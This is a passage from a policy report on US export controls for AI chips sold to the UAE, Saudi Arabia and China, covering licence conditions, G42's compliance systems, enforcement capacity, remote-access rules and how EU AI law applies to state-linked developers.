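BIS announced on 13 May, two days before the first deadline, that it would rescind the rule. It had still not formally done so by January 2026, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. BIS had also promised a replacement, but its head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress on 14 July 2026 that the administration no longer intended to write one, Morgan Lewis reports. A Gulf data centre therefore has no general published standard to meet apart from the voluntary programme, and its obligations depend on what its owner and its government negotiate.

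### Half a million chips a year

The largest of these negotiations became public during President Trump's visit to the Gulf in May 2025. Hawkins and colleagues reported that the American and Emirati governments were discussing 500,000 of the most advanced chips a year for the UAE until 2027. A fifth would go to G42 and the rest to American companies building data centres there.

Over the life of the deal, G42 could have bought computing power equal to 1 million to 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. This was about four times what the Diffusion Rule would have allowed, which implies a limit of roughly 250,000 to 375,000 chips under that rule. These figures come from people who spoke anonymously during the talks. In October, Chavez still described the agreement as preliminary and its duration as uncertain.

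The UAE made broad commitments to protect American technology from diversion, but five months later the two sides had not settled the details. Chavez expected the licences to ban Chinese technology and personnel, require auditable logs and give American officials inspection rights. Licences with all these terms would be much stricter than Microsoft's agreement with G42 appears to be.

American officials also wanted the UAE to invest in the United States. In March 2025 the UAE pledged $1.4 trillion over ten years, more than two and a half times its annual output. The officials then asked for reciprocal investment as they approved chips for the UAE, and G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, promised that the company would match in the United States whatever it built at home.

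An investment pledge does not directly keep chips from Chinese users, but it could strengthen deterrence a little, because American courts have jurisdiction over Emirati data centres in Texas or New York. However, it also gives American officials a reason to overlook a minor breach, since a dispute over chips could put the investment at risk.

### American operators first

The first large licences of the Trump administration went to American companies. In September 2025 Microsoft received permission to ship more than 60,000 Nvidia chips to the UAE under safeguards that the company called "stringent" but did not publish. The following month Washington approved exports to the UAE for other American companies, including Oracle, after the UAE agreed to invest an unspecified amount in return, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025).

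G42 was still waiting. Its spokesperson told Semafor that the company had built its security to exceed licence conditions. Semafor added that G42 had obtained export licences with those measures in place during the Biden administration, and judged that the company could offer few further improvements.

On 19 November, the Commerce Department approved sales to G42 and Humain. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, Nvidia's most advanced chips at the time. Diplomacy and investment probably mattered more to the decision than any change in G42's security, since no publicly known change explains it. The crown prince of Saudi Arabia was visiting the White House that week, and Sheikh Tahnoon had travelled to Washington repeatedly during the year to ask for chips.

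The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made the approvals conditional on both companies "meeting rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not list those requirements. It added that BIS "is engaging with the companies regarding these requirements", which suggests that officials announced the sales before settling the terms.

The small volumes also gave Washington some protection, because a buyer still waiting for most of its order has a strong reason to follow the rules. Humain had announced earlier the same day that it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, as Hancock notes in *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* (2026), and the approval covered less than 6 per cent of that.

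### Inside the Regulated Technology Environment

Most of what the public knows about the security conditions comes from G42. The company puts American chips in its Regulated Technology Environment (RTE), a secured computing environment it developed with guidance from both governments. G42 (2025) describes the RTE as "approved under" Commerce Department and BIS guidelines, but does not quite say that BIS inspected and approved it. G42 also says that the controls align with the principles of NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security measures. A company can say this without having an outside auditor test each measure.

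G42's summary of the RTE lists physical and logical access controls, staff screening, logging and segregation. Semafor's account of the company's data centres shows more clearly what these measures involve.

Physical access controls limit who can get near the machines, and logical controls limit who can log in. G42 restricts access to its buildings and equips them only with Western hardware, to avoid Chinese back doors. It encrypts its computing systems to FIPS 140-2, a US government standard for cryptographic equipment. Encryption protects data on a stolen drive, but it won't stop an authorised user from misusing the system.

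G42 screens workers and visitors and, according to Semafor, does not allow Chinese nationals to work in the data centres. The rule is easy to enforce, but Chinese intelligence could recruit someone with a different passport. It is also narrower than the rule in Microsoft's 2024 licence, which reportedly covered everyone from D:5 countries, including Russians and Iranians.

G42's summary does not mention customer checks, but Semafor reports that the company screens its customers thoroughly, and its agreement with Microsoft requires it to do so. G42 has also committed to checking its business partners against the US government's consolidated list of restricted parties. This will identify Huawei but may miss a new company in Singapore with no history and undisclosed Chinese backers.

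Logging can help identify such a company after it has become a customer. G42's systems record activity in the data centres in real time, including how much computing power each customer uses. A start-up that claimed to run a translation service but used 10,000 chips continuously for weeks might well be training a large model for somebody else. The logs belong to G42, but whether BIS sees them, and in how much detail, depends on the unpublished reporting requirements.

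Segregation means keeping the regulated chips apart from other systems. For example, G42 physically separates its computing equipment from its security cameras and cooling systems, so a hacker who breaks into the cooling system cannot reach the servers through it.

Semafor traces this design partly to Emirati worries about the United States. The US Cloud Act of 2018 lets prosecutors demand customers' data from American technology companies even when the data is stored abroad, and the UAE saw this as a threat to its sovereignty. G42 therefore began to build secure systems partly to keep data out of the reach of foreign governments, including the US government, which now has to be satisfied with G42's security.

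All these controls protect better against thieves, hackers and dishonest customers than against G42's own leadership. If Tahnoon ordered the company to give an Emirati agency or a foreign partner access to the chips, staff could create an account, and the access system would treat the new user as legitimate. The logs would record this, but they would help US officials only if G42 had to hand over complete logs or admit inspectors who could check them against the machines.

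### Humain's conditions

Much less is known about Humain. In October 2025 Chavez found no public security agreement between Humain and AWS or Nvidia, its main American partners at the time. Humain was not a Validated End User, and the United States and Saudi Arabia had not announced a framework like the one with the UAE.

The two partnerships also differed in who would control the chips. AWS was to run its own servers and cloud services in its Saudi "AI Zone", much as Microsoft does in Abu Dhabi, so an American company would decide who could log in. Humain, whose chairman is the crown prince, was to operate the data centres it planned with Nvidia, starting with 18,000 GB300s, and would decide who could log in there.

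In its statement on the November approvals, the Commerce Department referred to a new US–Saudi AI partnership and imposed the same "rigorous" requirements, in the same words, on Humain and G42. The department did not say whether the detailed terms were also the same. Chavez had expected both the Saudi and Emirati licences to require audit logs, allow inspections, and ban Chinese technology and personnel.

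Saudi Arabia has no equivalent of the UAE's list of approved entities, so Humain still depends on licences. It could need another approval before it finishes installing the roughly 27,000 Nvidia chips planned from late 2026, which are only a small part of its programme. Humain may buy the equivalent of 35,000 GB300s, but each of the newer chips due in 2027 would presumably count as more than one GB300, and it may already have used some of the allowance.

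Congress could also change the terms. Hancock reports that lawmakers want to add several chip-control bills, including the Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act, to the annual defence bill. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, told Hancock that the G42 and Humain deals rest on existing agreements between governments. Those agreements make a change at Nvidia less likely to end the deals, but they would not prevent Congress from adding conditions.

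### What still binds G42

On 10 July 2026 BIS allowed exporters to send G42 advanced chips without a licence. The Federal Register notice does not mention the RTE. It sets no limit on how many chips G42 may receive, and it does not require the company to report on its customers.

Under the EAR, it is doubtful that the conditions of the November 2025 approval will apply to the first 35,000 chips for as long as G42 has them. Section 750.7(i) generally releases an exporter from a licence's conditions once the goods it shipped no longer need a licence, although the exporter remains liable for any earlier breach. BIS could argue that it never meant a nine-month exemption for two named companies to cancel security terms that took months to negotiate. The July rule doesn't address the point. G42 may also have given BIS written undertakings that do not depend on the licence, but if so, they are not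 public.

The general law still applies, including the controls in Part 744 of the EAR on dangerous uses and listed parties. Skadden advises exporters to keep checking the parties to each sale, the intended use and any sanctions, and to keep records. These rules prohibit certain outcomes, but they don't require G42 to screen its staff or separate its servers from its cooling system.

The agreement between the two governments may require more. BIS described licence-free access as consistent with the May 2025 framework, so American officials presumably still expect the UAE to honour its security commitments. But the framework binds the Emirati government, so if G42 cut back its security, the United States would have to complain to that government, and the official responsible might be G42's chairman.

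Microsoft can still enforce its contract, but only for the systems the contract covers. For other systems, G42's main obligation is its public promise that advanced American chips will operate inside the RTE. G42 has a good reason to keep that promise until April 2027, because it will want BIS to renew its approval. If BIS renewed the approval without conditions, G42 would have less reason to keep the promise.

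G42 has described its security controls in some detail, but it may no longer be legally required to maintain them for new chips. Humain must still meet licence conditions, though the public knows much less about its security.

### The terms for selling H200s to China

Washington was more open about its terms for China. In December 2025 President Trump announced that he would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, an older Nvidia chip than the GB300, if the US government received 25 per cent of the revenue. In January 2026 BIS set out the conditions in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). BIS had previously presumed that it would refuse licence applications for these chips, but it now considers them case by case if the exporter meets the conditions.

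The rule covers chips below two performance limits. One is on memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip moves data to and from its memory. The other is on total processing performance (TPP), which is

TPP = trillions of operations per second × length of each operation in bits

The H200 can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. AMD's MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900. The limit is 21,000, so BIS seems to have set it just above AMD's chip.

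Several conditions protect American buyers. The exporter must show that the sale will not delay orders from customers in the United States or take manufacturing capacity away from chips meant for them. For each product, the total computing power it ships to China and Macau must not exceed half of what it has shipped to American customers. If Nvidia had delivered a million H200s in the United States, for example, it could send up to 500,000 to China.

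An independent American laboratory with no financial interest in the sale must also test each shipment in the United States before it leaves. The laboratory can test a sample to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter claimed. Chips made abroad must therefore enter the United States first, where a 25 per cent tariff applies to them, as Baker McKenzie explains. The government collects its share of the revenue through this tariff.

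The exporter must also confirm that the chips are not for military or intelligence use and that no banned party will have remote access to them. It must describe the physical security of the customer's data centre and how the customer checks its own customers, and give BIS the required list of remote users.

A Chinese buyer that rents out computing power also may not transfer the weights of a model trained on the chips to anyone not disclosed in the licence application, unless BIS agrees. On a literal reading, this would stop Alibaba from training a Qwen model on licensed H200s and then publishing it for anyone to download. The condition is unusual because it restricts models trained on the chips as well as the chips themselves.

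BIS can check the exporter's statements by "any methods it deems appropriate", but the rule gives American officials no right to enter a Chinese data centre. Nvidia has to vouch for what its customers do, relying on them for much of the information. The rule is also stricter about Chinese companies abroad than about the same companies at home. BIS still presumes it will refuse a license for an H200 going to an Alibaba data centre in Malaysia, where American officials could probably arrange a visit more easily.

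### How BIS applied the China terms

Companies asked to sell 3,444,160 chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and BIS approved 879,868 of them, about a quarter. The House Foreign Affairs Committee made these figures public in November, when it released licensing records in *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026).

The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, according to Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). All four companies are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. That list is separate from the EAR's definition of a military end user, so BIS did not necessarily break its own rule by approving them. But the condition excluding military users is not very demanding if it allows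 sales to companies that the Pentagon associates with the Chinese military.

The committee also criticised some of the other parties to the sales. It called three firms named on several Nvidia applications possible fronts for smuggling, citing public reports that raised questions about them. The reports do not prove that any of the three diverted chips, but they show how much depends on the checks an exporter makes before certifying anything.

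Very few of the approved chips seem to have reached China. Commerce official David Peters told Congress in February that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s there, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). In July, Kessler said there had been "very few" shipments. Nvidia has since stopped shipping H200s to China, despite having some licences, according to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026). The conditions on customers have therefore hardly been tested in practice.

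| | Microsoft's agreement with G42 (2024) | Approvals for G42 and Humain (November 2025) | H200-class sales to China (January 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the duties | G42 and Microsoft, under contract | G42 and Humain | The exporter, which vouches for its customer |
| Limit on volume | None known | Equivalent of 35,000 GB300s each | Half of US shipments of the same product |
| Customer checks | Yes, to exclude Chinese entities | Unpublished; G42 says it screens customers | Yes, plus a list of certain remote users |
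| Staff screening | Unpublished | Unpublished; G42 excludes Chinese nationals | Not required |
| Outside testing of chips | None known | None known | By an American laboratory before export |
| Main sanction | Penalties and arbitration in London | Presumably loss of permission to buy | Refusal or loss of the licence |
| Is the text public? | No | No | Yes |
| Position in December 2026 | Covers only some Microsoft systems | Humain needs licences; G42's duties are uncertain | In force, but Nvidia has stopped shipping H200s |

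### Whether to publish the conditions

The Middle East Institute argued in January 2026, mainly on commercial grounds, that the Commerce Department should publish what it requires of G42 and Humain. It said chipmakers and data-centre operators could invest with more confidence if they knew the rules, and other countries could prepare to meet the same standard. It also wanted a fixed timetable for deliveries, because an advanced chip loses much of its value while its buyer waits for permission.

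Publishing the Gulf terms would also let outsiders notice a breach or favourable treatment. The China terms are public, so anyone can compare them with the approvals for Tencent and Alibaba, but only the governments and companies involved can make that comparison for the Gulf.

Congress can learn somewhat more than the public. According to *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks and Warren Invoke Power*, from Rep. Meeks's office, the Commerce Department must give the chair or senior minority member of the relevant committees any licensing information they request, including the conditions. Mast used his authority to publish records about China. A similar release about G42 could show whether the November 2025 terms remained in force after the July rule.

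There are reasonable arguments for secrecy. A detailed account of a data centre's defences would help someone who wanted to break in, and licence applications contain customers' names and other commercial information. The ruler behind a state-linked firm may also privately accept American inspectors whom he would have to refuse if his own public, or Beijing, knew about them. If publication led to weaker conditions, it could make the chips easier to divert.

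The first two arguments justify withholding details, but not withholding the general duties. BIS published its requirement that H200 buyers have physical security without revealing their building layouts, and it could do the same for the Gulf. The diplomatic argument is harder to answer, because outsiders cannot know what Abu Dhabi or Riyadh conceded in private. But secrecy also makes it easier for the governments to drop a condition later without explaining why.

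## How compliance is checked and where it fails

American officials still have to find out whether G42 and Humain are keeping whatever promises they made in private. For any cluster of chips, they need to know where the chips are, who uses them, what they compute, and who receives the results or the know-how. Today's tools are good at locating chips, less good at identifying users, and poor at establishing the other two.

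### Four questions about a cluster

The chips' location is the easiest thing to check. An inspector can walk through a data centre, count the cabinets and compare serial numbers with shipping records. G42's first 35,000 chips would fill fewer than 500 cabinets at 72 chips each, which one person could count in a day.

A checker needs more than account records to identify users. The operator knows which customer logged in, but the customer may be working for someone else or have owners it hasn't disclosed.

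Logs can help distinguish a long training run from a chatbot, for which demand rises and falls with the time of day. But they may not show what the model being trained is for, because training a model to find diseased crops in satellite images can look much like training one to find tanks.

The models and expertise developed with the chips are even harder to track. A model with 200 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 400 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive, so someone could carry it out of the building without moving any chips. An engineer who knows how to build another model could also leave and take that knowledge elsewhere.

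| Tool | Where are the chips? | Who uses them? | What do they compute? | Who gets the results or know-how? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit by an export control officer | Yes | Little | No | No |
| Remote location check | Approximately | No | No | No |
| Checks on customers and their owners | No | Yes, unless they hide who is behind them | Only what they declare | No |
| Usage logs and cryptographic tracking | No | Which account, but not who is behind it | Partly | No |
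| Intelligence gathering | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes |

### G42's Assurance Compute Framework

On 23 February 2026 G42 proposed to answer most of these questions itself, with a system it calls the Assurance Compute Framework. The framework is G42's contribution to Pax Silica, a State Department effort to secure the AI supply chain. G42 announced only its "intent to develop and implement" the system and left out most technical details.

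G42 would start by verifying where each regulated chip is and that the company still has physical control of it. It hasn't explained how, but one known method is to measure delay. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs the number with a secret key and sends it back, and the server times the reply. The chip can then be no farther away than about

d = v × t / 2

where v is the speed of signals in optical fibre, roughly 200,000 kilometres a second, and t is the time for the round trip. A chip that answers a server in Abu Dhabi within 10 milliseconds is within about 1,000 kilometres of it. That rules out China, though not southern Iran.

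G42 also intends to use cryptography to track how much computing its customers do, down to the level of the "token", which it doesn't define but probably means a fragment of text that a model processes. In a typical design, the system signs each log entry and adds a digital fingerprint of the previous one, so that later changes or deletions can be detected. This doesn't show whether the entries were true or complete when the system wrote them.

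Officials could use token counts as a rough check on what a cluster is doing. A model needs about two operations per parameter to process one token, so a 200-billion-parameter model needs about 4 × 10^11 operations per token. At the speed and efficiency assumed in the earlier training example, 10,000 chips could process about 10 million tokens a second. If G42's records showed only 1 million tokens a second while the chips were drawing full power, officials would have good reason to ask what else was running. They could not be sure anything was wrong, because chips often run chatbots much less efficiently than that example assumes.

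End-user verification would connect each user and workload to an approved customer and purpose. It depends on ordinary investigation more than any other check does, because cryptography can prove which account ran a job but not who owns the company behind the account.

G42 would then combine the information in a "common operating picture", a military term for a single display that several commands share. It is supposed to show continuously where the chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorised. G42 also promises "structured engagement channels" with regulators, which could mean a live feed to Washington or a quarterly meeting. American officials would learn much more from the underlying records than from a summary by G42.

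It is unclear how much of this exists. The Regulated Technology Environment, where the chips are to operate, already had access controls and logs. The location checks, the cryptographic records and the shared picture were all still plans in February, and neither G42 nor either government appears to have announced since then that any of them is in operation. BIS gave G42 licence-free access to chips in July, so the company already has much of what it could have hoped to gain by building the system.

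### A monitor designed by the monitored firm

Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, praised the plan before a House committee the day after G42 announced it. Combs reports in *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work* that Helberg called it a voluntary pilot for a possible model and said G42 had "agreed to build" a picture that could give American policymakers "total transparency". G42's own account mentions an intention but no agreement. A system that tracks chips and workloads would also not provide total transparency, because it would not track finished models or engineers after they leave the building.

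Senate Banking Democrats object that because G42 owns the framework, it can set standards that help it buy more chips rather than keep chips away from America's adversaries. A company in that position could, for example, measure location precisely but check who owns its customers only loosely.

Self-monitoring is normal in regulated industries. Banks build their own systems for spotting money laundering, since no government could watch every transaction. But examiners can enter a bank, test its system and demand the records behind it. G42's announcement names no outside auditor and gives nobody a right to test the framework, so the Democrats are right on this point. Their objection would be much weaker if BIS or an independent laboratory could run its own tests and compare the results with G42's.

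The design may also spread to other countries in the region, along with any weaknesses it has. G42 offers it as a blueprint for other Pax Silica countries, and Morgan Lewis expects the compliance systems Emirati companies have already built to shape what Washington asks of others in the region.

The American side's independence is also in doubt. The Democrats' report says that Peng Xiao and Martin Edelman, G42's chief executive and general counsel, joined the board of the Trump family's cryptocurrency company after Sheikh Tahnoon invested in it. The Jerusalem Post's *Secret CIA mission reportedly boosted US-UAE AI cooperation* relays a Wall Street Journal report that a former CIA operative who had investigated G42's links to China later helped Abu Dhabi meet Washington's security demands. His knowledge of what American intelligence worries about could improve G42's controls. Neither account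 shows that an official overlooked a breach, but both strengthen the case for an auditor independent of both governments.

### One officer in Dubai

Export control officers are the Bureau of Industry and Security's own inspectors abroad, special agents posted to embassies and consulates. The bureau's *Export Control Officer (ECO) Program* lists eleven positions worldwide. One is in Dubai, and that office also covers Israel and Malta.

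The officers make two kinds of visit. In a pre-licence check, they find out whether a buyer is genuine before BIS decides on an application. In a post-shipment verification, they confirm that the buyer received the goods and is using them lawfully. BIS can also carry out post-shipment verifications on goods that needed no licence, so the officer in Dubai can still ask to see the chips that G42 imports under the July rule. But BIS makes no pre-licence check when there is no licence application.

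Officers who check compliance in the UAE have more than AI chips to cover. The International Trade Administration's *United Arab Emirates Country Commercial Guide* describes a thriving re-export business, most of it in Dubai and some in smaller emirates such as Sharjah. A day spent at a G42 data centre leaves an officer less time to check the trading companies that pass other American goods through the country's ports. Small buyers scattered among many warehouses are also much harder to check than large campuses, which are easy to find and where a missing cabinet would be noticeable.

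The number of inspectors is uncertain. Export Compliance Daily's *House Bill Would Add Export Control Officers at BIS* (2025) reports that Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove introduced a bill in July 2025 to raise the number of officers from 11 to at least 20. A year later, Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that the bureau had 25 enforcement officials overseas and wanted 65 (*FY27 BIS Budget*, 2026). BIS may have added officers in between, or Kessler may have counted other staff. The first explanation is somewhat more likely because Torres Trade Law's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (2026) describes the 40 additional posts as export control officers.

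Either number is small for the job. BIS processed 30,500 licences in 2025, about 1,200 for each of the 25 officials, who also have to watch goods that move without a licence.

Officials say they can't keep up. Kessler testified that enforcement resources were "spread too thin" and that staff had more cases and leads than they could handle. He asked for $301 million for enforcement in the 2027 financial year, up from $122 million, and for 669 positions instead of 299. That would a little more than double a unit he said should be "orders of magnitude larger". Peters, who runs export enforcement, had told Congress in February that the misuse of American technology was growing in ways that "plainly outpace our current resources" (*Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*, 2026). His enforcement budget was $87 million in the 2025 financial year.

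Both men had a reason to exaggerate the shortage, because they were asking for money, but also a reason to play it down, because they were defending the administration's record. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a critic of the administration, described the same problem in a letter that the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published in July. She wrote that the Commerce Department had lost about a fifth of its staff and that the average licence application took 62 days in 2025, up from 38 in 2023. The staffing figure covers the whole department, and Warren asked BIS for its own.

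In the deterrence comparison, a shortage of inspectors lowers p, the chance that a regulator discovers a breach. It lowers p less for G42 than for an obscure trading company, because Microsoft is present in G42's data centres and American intelligence agencies watch the company. The most serious public allegation against G42 came from people familiar with the agencies' intelligence.

### The missile allegation

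On 25 October 2025 the Financial Times reported that US agencies had obtained intelligence in 2022 that G42 had provided technology to Huawei. According to that intelligence, China had used the technology to extend the range of two air-to-air missiles, the PL-15 and PL-17. A longer range would give Chinese fighter pilots more time to fire at American aircraft in a war over Taiwan. Two of the newspaper's sources said the technology included software to optimise the missiles' flight, according to Middle East Eye's *UAE firm provided technology for China to upgrade missiles*.

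The sourcing is substantial but anonymous. An article on the Indian news site India.com, *Big Expose* (2025), refers to six people familiar with the intelligence, two of whom named Huawei as the recipient. It also reports that some American officials were more cautious about the intelligence than others, and that they disagreed over whether G42 knew the technology would help the Chinese military, since the software could have had civilian uses. The public has seen no document, and FDD's *New Tech Transfer Between UAE and China* (2025), a policy brief that favours stricter controls on the Gulf, describes G42's involvement as unconfirmed.

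G42 denied the report, rejecting "false and defamatory allegations" from sources "with questionable motive and intent", according to The Week's *UAE allegedly gave China the key PL-15 missile tech* (2025). Officials who opposed chip sales to the UAE had a motive to leak the intelligence, and the report appeared less than a month before Washington approved G42's first 35,000 chips. That motive could explain the timing of the leak, but we can't judge from it whether the intelligence was accurate.

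Some versions of the story go further than the evidence. A former senior CIA expert quoted by the newspaper said that China had spent the 2010s building and delivering missiles that outranged their American equivalents. G42 was founded only in 2018, so it could at most have helped improve weapons already far along. Senate Banking Democrats also call the technology American, while Middle East Eye calls it G42's and reports that the UAE may not have broken any law. If the software contained no controlled American technology, the EAR probably didn't apply to it.

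G42 and Huawei were working closely together at the time, so something could plausibly have passed from G42 to Huawei. It is much less certain that G42 knowingly helped to improve a missile.

Even if only part of it were true, the case would be a problem for chip monitoring, because software and the expertise to use it can move between business partners while their servers stay in place. Neither an officer in Dubai counting every chip at G42 nor a location check would have detected such a transfer. A usage log might have recorded flight simulations, but those could be routine for G42's aeronautics and satellite businesses. American agencies learned of the alleged transfer through intelligence, which they can't easily show to a court or even describe to the company.

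### Remote access

A company can also use a chip without receiving it, through remote access. It rents computing power in another country's data centre, sends its data and instructions over a network and gets back the output, which may be a trained model.

For years, remote access to chips was largely outside the export rules. BIS concluded in 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the EAR, and reaffirmed this in 2014 (Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). A Chinese laboratory that could not import an Nvidia chip could therefore rent time on one in Southeast Asia.

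The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closes much of that gap. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre that supplies significant computing power to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in a D:5 country or Macau. Under the EAR, awareness of a high probability counts as knowledge. If a data centre takes on such a customer after the chips have arrived, its owner or operator needs a licence too.

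"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), the measure BIS also uses in its terms for H200 sales to China. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS adds up the computing power across linked data centres, so a provider can't treat a single networked system as several small ones. An H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold comes to

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

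By the earlier estimate, 10,000 chips of about this speed could train a 200-billion-parameter model in 52 days, while 760 would take nearly two years. The threshold therefore restricts training large models far more than training small ones or running finished ones.

The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that a shopping or social media app shows its users. BIS reasons that these don't pose the same threat to national security. The exemption is sensible in principle, but the same chips can recommend videos and then train a language model later the same day. A provider that relies on the exemption needs to know what its customer is computing, and it can only partly determine this from logs.

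The rule also applies to G42, because BIS placed the rule in Part 744 of the EAR, which G42's approval does not override. G42 would need a licence to rent more than the threshold amount of computing power to a Chinese company. This gives G42 at least one legal duty about its customers that does not depend on its contract with Microsoft or on its promises. But the rule doesn't give American officials access to G42's data centres or require G42 to share its logs.

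Unusually for a Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulation, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the remote-access rule, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). BIS still has to enforce it, which means supervising data centres around the world with an enforcement staff that was already overburdened in July. Data centres will do most of the daily checking, although they earn money from the customers they are supposed to investigate.

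It is too early to measure the rule's effects. Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to keep doing so. BIS will consider applications case by case, so some of these arrangements may continue.

BIS used the same rule to remove most of the AI Diffusion Rule from the regulations, including a classification for AI model weights. That classification would have let BIS control where some of the most powerful models were sent after training, but the government never enforced it. The EAR now restrict who can rent a large cluster in Abu Dhabi more tightly than they restrict who can receive a model that an Emirati company trains there.

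### The owner-state's own use

The checks are designed to detect forbidden places and people, above all Chinese ones. They help little when the user is the government that backs the firm. An Emirati ministry could use American chips to search phone records and camera footage for critics of the government, or the armed forces could use them to select targets. Neither use would necessarily breach any export condition.

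The July rule let the UAE's government agencies and armed forces import chips freely. It also removed some missile-related restrictions and ended those on American support for Emirati drone programmes, according to Morgan Lewis. Squire Patton Boggs found that, on the face of the new country list, Emirati government bodies can now also qualify to receive intrusion software and network surveillance tools under a licence exception, if they meet its other conditions. BIS had not pointed out this consequence.

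Part 744 still prohibits some uses, such as work on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. BIS could also argue that its rules are meant to keep American technology from adversaries, and that the UAE is a defence partner to which the United States already sells weapons. Since the UAE's military can buy American helicopters and fighter jet parts, it will probably be allowed to buy computers too. The policy is coherent, but it means the export rules don't protect the people an Emirati agency might watch.

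Senate Banking Democrats quote a New York Times report that Peng Xiao previously ran a social media app that American intelligence agencies had identified as an Emirati government spy tool. According to the report, the government used the app to track users' movements and conversations. This is not evidence that G42 uses its American chips for similar surveillance, but none of the monitoring G42 has proposed is designed to detect such use.

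Suppose G42 built everything it announced in February, and an Emirati security agency then rented part of a cluster to analyse intercepted messages. The chips would be in Abu Dhabi, the user would be a government body in a category BIS had approved, and the logs would be complete. American officials checking the common operating picture would see that the customer and the chips were both authorised.

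## Whether AI safety laws reach state-linked developers

The American conditions on chip sales to the Gulf protect against diversion, but no published condition requires anyone to test the finished model. If G42 used its secured environment to train a model for an approved customer, and that model could help a beginner make a biological weapon, G42 could still be meeting all of those conditions. Preventing diversion and preventing harm from models overlap mainly in security, since protecting a model's weights from theft also keeps a dangerous model away from people who might misuse it.

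A state-linked developer has to look for such dangers only if a safety law applies to it. The EU, California and New York apply their laws above a FLOP threshold, while China's main rules apply only to services the public can use.

### How long 35,000 chips would take

The time a cluster needs to reach the European threshold of 10^25 operations, or the American one of 10^26, is

t = C / (n × s × u)

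where C is the number of operations, n is the number of processors, s is the speed of each one and u is the share of that speed that training achieves.

Nvidia sells its GB300 processors in cabinets of 72 and rates each cabinet at 360 × 10^15 16-bit operations a second. That figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut that skips some multiplications and that developers rarely use in training. Without sparsity, a cabinet runs at half that speed, which is 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second for each processor. At 40 per cent utilisation, each processor performs 10^15 useful operations a second.

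The word "chip" is ambiguous here. Nvidia uses the name GB300 for a unit that joins two graphics processors, which do the training, to one general-purpose processor. The November 2025 approvals for G42 and Humain could therefore cover either 35,000 or 70,000 graphics processors for each company. The earlier estimate that G42's chips would fill fewer than 500 cabinets was based on the lower number; with the higher number, they would fill nearly 1,000.

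| What one "chip" means | Graphics processors | Time to 10^25 | Time to 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One processor | 35,000 | 3.3 days | 33 days |
| A two-processor unit | 70,000 | 1.7 days | 17 days |

These processors perform 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast, so training in it would roughly halve the times. But keeping so many processors busy is difficult, and at 30 per cent utilisation the longest time in the table would rise to 44 days.

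G42 or Humain could therefore pass both thresholds within weeks of installing its first approved order, if it had the data and the engineers. About 1,300 processors, under 4 per cent of the number approved on the smaller reading, would reach the European threshold of 10^25 operations in 90 days.

### Placing a model on the European market

State ownership makes no difference to whether the EU's AI Act applies. SpringLex's *Article 2 Scope*, an annotated copy of the law, includes a definition under which the provider of a model can be a company or a "public authority, agency or other body", inside or outside the EU. G42, DeepSeek and the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), which belongs to an Abu Dhabi government council, can therefore all be providers.

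A developer takes on the EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models when it places one on the EU market, even if the model is free. Under the European Commission's guidelines, offering a model for download from a public repository or through a cloud service counts as placing it on the market. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission says they will guide its enforcement.

If the model also exceeds the threshold for presumed systemic risk, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the weights. The provider can argue that its model is safe despite its size, and the Commission can also designate a smaller model, for instance because it has many users.

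The power to designate could matter for Chinese developers, because some of their best models have taken little compute to train. Zhipu's GLM-5 took about 6.8 × 10^24 operations by the usual approximation. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, activates 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 3.3 × 10^24. These figures leave out later stages that also count under the Act, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. If those stages added half as much again, GLM-5 would just cross the threshold. Outsiders can't tell whether it does without Zhipu's records.

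A firm that adapts another developer's model may avoid the model duties. Under the guidelines, it becomes the provider of the new version only if its changes used more than about a third of the original training compute. MBZUAI and G42 built K2 Think on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Such adaptation usually uses much less compute than that, so they would probably not count as K2 Think's provider.

Providers outside the EU must also appoint an authorised representative inside it before they place a model on the market, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The representative keeps the model's documentation, responds to the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises these models) and must give up the role if the provider breaks the Act. This gives the Commission a contact in the EU, but the representative can't give inspectors access to a data centre in Riyadh. Developers who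 release a model under an open-source licence can be exempt from this duty and some of the paperwork, unless the model poses systemic risk.

### What the European law leaves out

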